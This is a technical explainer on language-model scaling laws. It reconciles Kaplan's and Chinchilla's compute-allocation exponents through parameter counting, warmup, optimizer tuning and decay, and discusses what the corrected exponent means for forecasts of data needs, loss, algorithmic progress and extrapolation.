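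Kaplan's correction formula assumes that a batch can never be too small. Porian's team instead found that the loss got worse again below some batch size, although they suspect that further tuning of β₂ might change this. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, also found a best batch size above the minimum. Schaipp fitted 246 AdamW configurations with a loss formula that has separate terms for batch size and number of steps. In that fit, the best batch size grew as about the 0.57 power of the number of training tokens. Porian's tuned batch sizes grow a little faster, as about the 0.67 power when tokens per parameter stay fixed.

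### What decay does and doesn't change

Matching the learning rate decay to each run lowered Porian's exponent from 0.602 to 0.571. Hoffmann's team expected a decrease, but this one was less than a tenth of the drop from 0.835 to 0.497. The final setup reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate after warmup, so decay is not needed to get Hoffmann's exponent.

Cosine decay lowers the loss. Porian's 108-million-parameter model reached about 3.44 with it, compared with about 3.53 in the warmup tests, and the benefit grew with compute. A developer training a model for use would want that improvement. A constant rate helps in measuring the exponent because a single run yields a valid loss at every budget it passes through. Porian's experiments with fixed schedules used about half as much compute as those with a separate cosine for each budget.

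Pearce and Song checked the same question on their five tiny models, counting all parameters, and got these exponents:

- 0.58 with one learning rate for all models and no decay
- 0.49 with the best learning rate for each model and no decay
- 0.46 with the best learning rates and a single cosine decay per model, as in Kaplan's study
- 0.49 with the best learning rates and six training lengths per model, each with its own cosine, as in Hoffmann's

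Moving from Kaplan's scheme to Hoffmann's raised the exponent by 0.03, but it should have lowered it if Hoffmann's explanation were right. The rise may just be noise with models this small. Choosing the learning rate separately for each model changed the exponent by 0.09, which fits what Porian's team found when they tuned the optimizer.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, found significantly worse scaling with a constant learning rate than with cosine decay, and noted the contrast with language models. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the excess loss falls strictly faster with training under exponential decay than under a constant rate. If decay sped up learning from data like this in language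 models, β in Hoffmann's loss formula would be larger and, with α unchanged, so would the allocation exponent β/(α + β), whereas Hoffmann's explanation requires decay to lower that exponent.

"Learning rate schedule" can also mean the warmup, and in that sense Hoffmann's team was partly right. Porian and colleagues consider this reading but think Hoffmann's team meant the decay, because the team's schedule test varied only the decay. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats a version of the old explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to extrapolation from early training instead of from runs trained to convergence. But compute-optimal runs stop short of convergence under Hoffmann's law too, so the use of unconverged runs can't by itself explain Kaplan's error.

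### Two reconciliations, two targets

The two 2024 papers that tried to explain the gap sought to reproduce different exponents from Kaplan's paper. Pearce and Song started from Hoffmann's loss formula, changed how parameters were counted, and got 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73. Porian's team started from Kaplan's training setup and got 0.835 and 0.864, close to his raw exponent of 0.88.

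Porian's team also ran an experiment that kept the tuned optimizer but went back to the long warmup and left the output head out of the count. The exponent was 0.717, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.72. Tuning the batch size therefore had nearly the same effect as using Kaplan's formula, even though the formula rests on a doubtful assumption about very small batches.

Pearce and Song got a value near 0.73 instead of 0.88, and the oversized batch explains this difference better than the warmup does. Porian and colleagues attribute the difference to Pearce and Song overlooking the warmup, but in the experiment above, Porian's own models give 0.717 with the long warmup still in place.

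Pearce and Song disagree with Porian about what explains the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50. In Pearce and Song's simulation, counting explains the whole gap, leaving no role for warmup. In Porian's experiments, counting and warmup each explain part of it. Pearce and Song call Porian's findings complementary to their own, and list differing warmup schedules among the things they left out. Porian's published comparison lacks the setup that would help most to settle the disagreement, which is a tuned optimizer and a short warmup with only the head left out of the count. An exponent near 0.72 in that setup would mean that warmup hardly matters once the optimizer is tuned, while one near 0.6 would mean that it matters a great deal.

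The share of the gap that each step in Porian's sequence closes depends on the order of the steps, because the faults interact. A long warmup, for example, does more harm when a run has few steps. The published numbers allow one check of how much the order matters. Tuning the optimizer lowers the RefinedWeb exponent by 0.118 if it comes first, from 0.835 to 0.717, and by 0.105 if it comes after the other two corrections, so the order makes little difference to this step. No such check is possible for the split between the head and the warmup, which together account for 0.220 if corrected after the tuning and 0.233 if corrected before it. Pearce and Song describe Porian's three causes as listed in decreasing order of significance, but the sequence can't establish that ranking.

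### Could the tuning have favoured the answer?

The most serious worry about Porian's result is that the tuning may have biased it toward Hoffmann's scaling law. His team chose the optimizer settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which is Hoffmann's ratio, and settings that suit this ratio might make it look best even if it isn't.

Porian's team replied that the original settings already favoured runs with more tokens per parameter, since those had enough steps, so tuning for such runs would gain little. They also used the search data to estimate the results with ideal settings for every model size and token-to-parameter ratio. The optimal model sizes barely moved, and the exponent changed by less than 0.032, further away from Kaplan's. Without the two smallest budgets, the exponent was 0.489 with the original settings and 0.500 with the ideal ones. This reply is fairly convincing for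 ratios below 20. Above 20, they had no search data and assumed that the penalty for imperfect tuning mirrors the penalty at ratios below 20. The estimate also covers only the smaller compute budgets, up to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

They also acknowledge that their experiments are limited in scale, with a largest compute budget less than a hundredth of the largest in Hoffmann's IsoFLOP experiments. They expect all three faults to matter less in larger models, where the head is a negligible part of the total, a fixed warmup is short compared with the run, and the loss depends less on exact optimizer settings. Software problems also caused some text to repeat, up to ten times in the tuning search and up to four times in some of the larger OpenWebText2 runs. They think this had little or no effect, and confirmed that the main RefinedWeb runs repeated no text.

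Their starting point also differed from Kaplan's study in that the models had a newer design and all began with the same learning rate. Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate as models grew, from about 0.0012 at 3 million non-embedding parameters to about 0.0003 at 1.5 billion. They did not try higher rates for short runs, but warned that such runs might benefit from them. They also said they might have neglected to tune some settings, including momentum, which controls how the optimizer averages past gradients.

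## What the corrected exponent means for forecasts

Forecasters extend the two rules to compute budgets many orders of magnitude larger than those Kaplan's team studied. At that scale, an exponent of 0.73 gives a much larger optimal model size than an exponent of 0.5.

### Data needs

A thousandfold increase in compute requires about 6.5 times as many tokens under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times as many under Chinchilla's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes about five years, and the text needed would grow by 46 percent a year under Kaplan's rule and double every year under Chinchilla's. A forecaster using Kaplan's rule would expect developers to need ten times as much text in six years, while one using Chinchilla's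 would expect it in little more than three.

Even a small departure from an exponent of one half can change a forecast noticeably when compute grows by a large factor. To plan its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, Meta fitted IsoFLOP curves to smaller runs and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* recomputes this projection from Meta's published plot and gets Meta's reported token exponent of 0.537. The exponent for model size is then 0.463, and a thousandfold increase in compute calls for 41 times as many tokens, compared with 32 times if both exponents were one half.

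These figures describe the compute-optimal split, which developers often depart from on purpose. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, so a developer who expects heavy use will train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. The allocation exponent alone therefore doesn't predict model sizes. It is a better guide for the largest models, which developers still frequently train near the optimum.

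### Loss

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the loss of the best model at each compute budget and found $L \propto C^{-0.057}$. Hoffmann's formula, with compute split optimally, gives a different kind of law:

$$L^* - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here γ is 0.155 with Hoffmann's original constants and 0.178 with Besiroglu's refit. Chinchilla's law may seem to promise progress three times as fast, but the two exponents measure different things. Kaplan's describes the whole loss, and γ describes only the part above the irreducible loss E. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the whole loss under Chinchilla's law is

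$$\frac{d \log L^*}{d \log C} = -\gamma\,\frac{L^* - E}{L^*}$$

This slope shrinks as the loss approaches E. With the refitted constants, where E is 1.82, the two laws make these predictions for a tenfold increase in compute:

| Loss now | Slope under Chinchilla's law | Loss after 10× compute, Chinchilla | Loss after 10× compute, Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | −0.097 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| 3.0 | −0.070 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
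| 2.5 | −0.049 | 2.27 | 2.19 |
| 2.0 | −0.016 | 1.94 | 1.75 |

The two laws almost agree near a loss of 3. In the last row, Kaplan's law predicts a lower loss than Chinchilla's law allows at any scale. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different text and tokenizers, which both affect the loss.

Pearce and Song tested whether Chinchilla's formula could have produced Kaplan's exponent. They reused their simulated training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, plotted the lowest loss at each level of non-embedding compute, and fitted a power law with no term for irreducible loss. The exponent was 0.069 with Besiroglu's constants and 0.066 with Hoffmann's.

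Excluding embeddings helps a scaling law with no loss floor fit the data. The loss curve is steep at first and then flattens when plotted against total compute. Removing the embedding compute shifts the runs that used the least compute furthest to the left, which stretches out the steep part and straightens the curve. Pearce and Song speculate that this is why Kaplan's team chose a form without a floor.

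The match is looser than for the allocation exponent. Their values are 16 to 21 percent above Kaplan's 0.057, and the gap is wider against Kaplan's batch-corrected value of 0.050, which is again the fairer comparison. Differences in parameter counting, Kaplan's small models and the missing loss floor in its fit explain most of the gap, but not all of it.

Porian and colleagues measured the loss directly and found that a power law with a floor, with an exponent of about 0.1, fitted their tuned-optimizer runs well. To test the fit, they trained a 901-million-parameter model using about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly three times their largest earlier budget. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. The same kind of fit extrapolated poorly for their other setups, so they suggest that a predictable loss trend is a sign of well-chosen training settings.

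Some of Kaplan's errors nearly cancel in a plot of loss against compute. The long warmup and untuned optimizer each raised the loss of low-compute runs by up to 0.5, while leaving out the head understated the compute those runs used. The curve from the Kaplan reproduction therefore lies almost on top of the fully corrected one, even though the two setups imply very different optimal model sizes. Kaplan's loss curve could thus be roughly right over the range his team measured, despite the wrong allocation rule.

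The value of about 0.1 is still well below 0.155 to 0.178. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 with the same tokenizer as Porian's team and slightly different data, and point out that Hoffmann's team used a different tokenizer and different text. The disagreement matters for long forecasts. A thousandfold increase in compute removes half of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.1, and 71 percent if it is 0.178. A single power law above a floor may also be too simple. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) fits the loss with a floor and two power-law terms.

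### Algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss. Moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's counts as progress by this measure because it achieves a lower loss with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the size of this gain.

They take Hoffmann's loss formula, with its original constants, as the truth. For a budget C, Kaplan's adjusted rule sets the model size and the number of tokens, and the formula gives the resulting loss, $L_K$. They then work out the smallest budget that could have reached this loss with the best split:

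$$C_{\text{needed}} = \frac{5.4 \times 10^{19}}{(L_K - 1.69)^{6.5}}$$

The compute of notable models in 2023 is estimated at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. With that budget, $C$, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.22. The best split between parameters and tokens reaches the same loss with a smaller budget, $C_{\text{needed}}$, of about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the gain, $C / C_{\text{needed}}$, is 3.7.

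The gain grows with scale because Kaplan's rule starves large models of data. Tokens grow only as $C^{0.27}$, so the data term of the loss falls as $C^{-0.076}$, half as fast as the reducible loss falls under the best split. The same calculation at other budgets, and with Besiroglu's constants, gives:

| Budget, FLOPs | Gain, Hoffmann's original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
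| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² (notable models, 2023) | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 5.88 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 14 | 6.5 |

The refitted constants are the better ones, so 3.7 is probably too high even if everything else in the calculation holds.

A larger problem is the assumption that developers had followed Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipes behind many of the models are unknown. With GPT-3, OpenAI moved in the direction Kaplan's team recommended but stopped far short of the rule. At GPT-3's budget of about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives more than 500 billion parameters and only about 100 billion tokens, and the calculated gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule is a factor of 11. With GPT-3's actual 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the gain is only about a factor of 3.

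In the revised version of their paper, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 compute levels, measured against the LSTM, a recurrent network that was the standard design for language models before the transformer. The total is roughly the product of three factors:

- 352 for replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 for switching to Chinchilla's rule
- 2.6 for improvements that help equally at every scale

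On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Chinchilla's rule accounts for about 16 percent of the total. The factor of 352 is the advantage of well-proportioned transformers minus what Kaplan's rule would have wasted. If developers never followed Kaplan's rule closely, part of the factor of 3.7 belongs in the transformer factor, and the total stays the same.

The total is much less certain than the 3.7. It comes from extrapolating experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Even with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860.

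### Beyond the fitted range

All these forecasts extend a fitted law far past its data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far a law can safely be extrapolated. Only 13 of them trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

One source of error is the parabola that many teams fit to each IsoFLOP curve. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tests this method on artificial data with no noise. The parabola finds the right minimum if α and β are equal, but otherwise the true curve is lopsided and the parabola's minimum falls slightly to one side. For Chinchilla's constants, the error in the optimal token count is 0.3 percent when the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1 percent when they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times that size.

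In the idealised case, this error is the same at every budget, so it shifts the whole line without changing its slope, which is the exponent. In real experiments, the sampled sizes are often not centred on the best one. If the resulting error changes with the budget, it also changes the slope.

For Llama 3, the parabola method overestimates the best number of tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs by about 60 percent, compared with fitting the whole loss formula directly. For the same compute budget, this makes the recommended model about 38 percent too small. The mistake wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90 percent interval $412,000 to $2.9 million), because loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and tokens. But a forecast of data demand based on this method would be too high by the full 60 percent.

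The two methods gave nearly the same results on Llama 3 once budgets were excluded where the sampled sizes were badly off-centre or the curve was too flat. Similar filtering of Hoffmann's data cut the estimated waste, when extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, from 37.9 percent of compute to 12.5 percent.

Many teams now train every model at 20 tokens per parameter, and such runs cannot show whether 20 is the right number. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why. Suppose every run uses D = kN and the two exponents are equal. The loss formula then becomes

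$$L = E + \frac{A + Bk^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The data determine the sum in the numerator, but any mixture of A and B with the same sum fits equally well. The best split depends on that mixture. If the exponents differ slightly, the runs contain a very small amount of information about the mixture.

Kricheli and colleagues derive a test of whether a set of ratios is varied enough to separate A from B. Of 24 published designs, 13 fail, most by less than a factor of four. Hoffmann's design passes easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Passing doesn't guarantee accurate exponents, but it rules out one way Chinchilla's result could have been an accident of the design.

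The loss formula itself may be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the ratio of about 20 is robust to errors in the parameter counts, but they kept Hoffmann's formula, in which model size and data make separate contributions to the loss. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They add one exponent, k, to account for this:

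$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. Raising the bracket to a power doesn't change where its minimum is, so the allocation exponent is still β/(α + β). But the fitted values of α and β change, so the recommended split does too.

On two large sets of training runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula was more accurate than Hoffmann's, especially for models trained on unusually large or small amounts of data. One set, Farseer, has 404 runs with up to 6.4 billion parameters. For Farseer, the new formula predicts that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as $C^{-0.11}$, which corresponds to an allocation exponent of about 0.56. Two estimates that assume no loss formula give about 0.57. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the same runs, gives about 0.49.

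Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, Hoffmann's formula gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter on this data, while the alternatives give 20 to 40. The first ratio corresponds to a 94-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the others to models with 290 to 410 billion parameters trained on 8 to 12 trillion. The paper calls this an extrapolation of one order of magnitude, but its fitting grid ends at 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly 5,000 times lower. The fitted trends imply that the formulas already differ by a factor of roughly three to six at the top of the grid, so only part of the gap at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs comes from the exponent.

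The direction of the drift also varies between sets of runs. In the second set, which Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the best ratio rises with compute, and the fitted constants imply an allocation exponent of about 0.46. On Hoffmann's data, k is 0.77 and the new formula predicts about as well as the old one. The exponent seems to depend on the training text and recipe, and it may vary by 0.05 or more on either side of 0.5.

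McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a much wider range of exponents in *Gemstones*. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters in unusually varied shapes, from 3 to 80 layers, and saved over 4,000 checkpoints. The exponent ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on which checkpoints, learning-rate settings and fitting method they used. They included embeddings in the parameter count throughout.

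The top value deserves little weight because it comes from checkpoints past 120 billion tokens. By then even the largest model had seen 60 tokens per parameter, so the fit had few runs near the optimum. The fits of Hoffmann's loss formula are harder to dismiss, since they gave about 0.70 both for all checkpoints and for those up to 100 billion tokens. McLeish and colleagues also picked five models from Hoffmann's data that resembled five of their own, and refitting Hoffmann's formula to those five raised its exponent from 0.51 to 0.61. Some guides to scaling laws consider five models enough.

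Most of these comparisons vary the checkpoints or the fitting method, so they don't isolate the effect of model shape on the exponent. But shape does affect loss. Deep, narrow models reached the lowest loss for a given number of FLOPs, while wide, shallow ones did better for a given number of GPU hours because the training software ran them more efficiently. A developer who pays for GPU time may therefore want a different model from the one that is optimal in FLOPs, although software that splits layers across processors could change that result.
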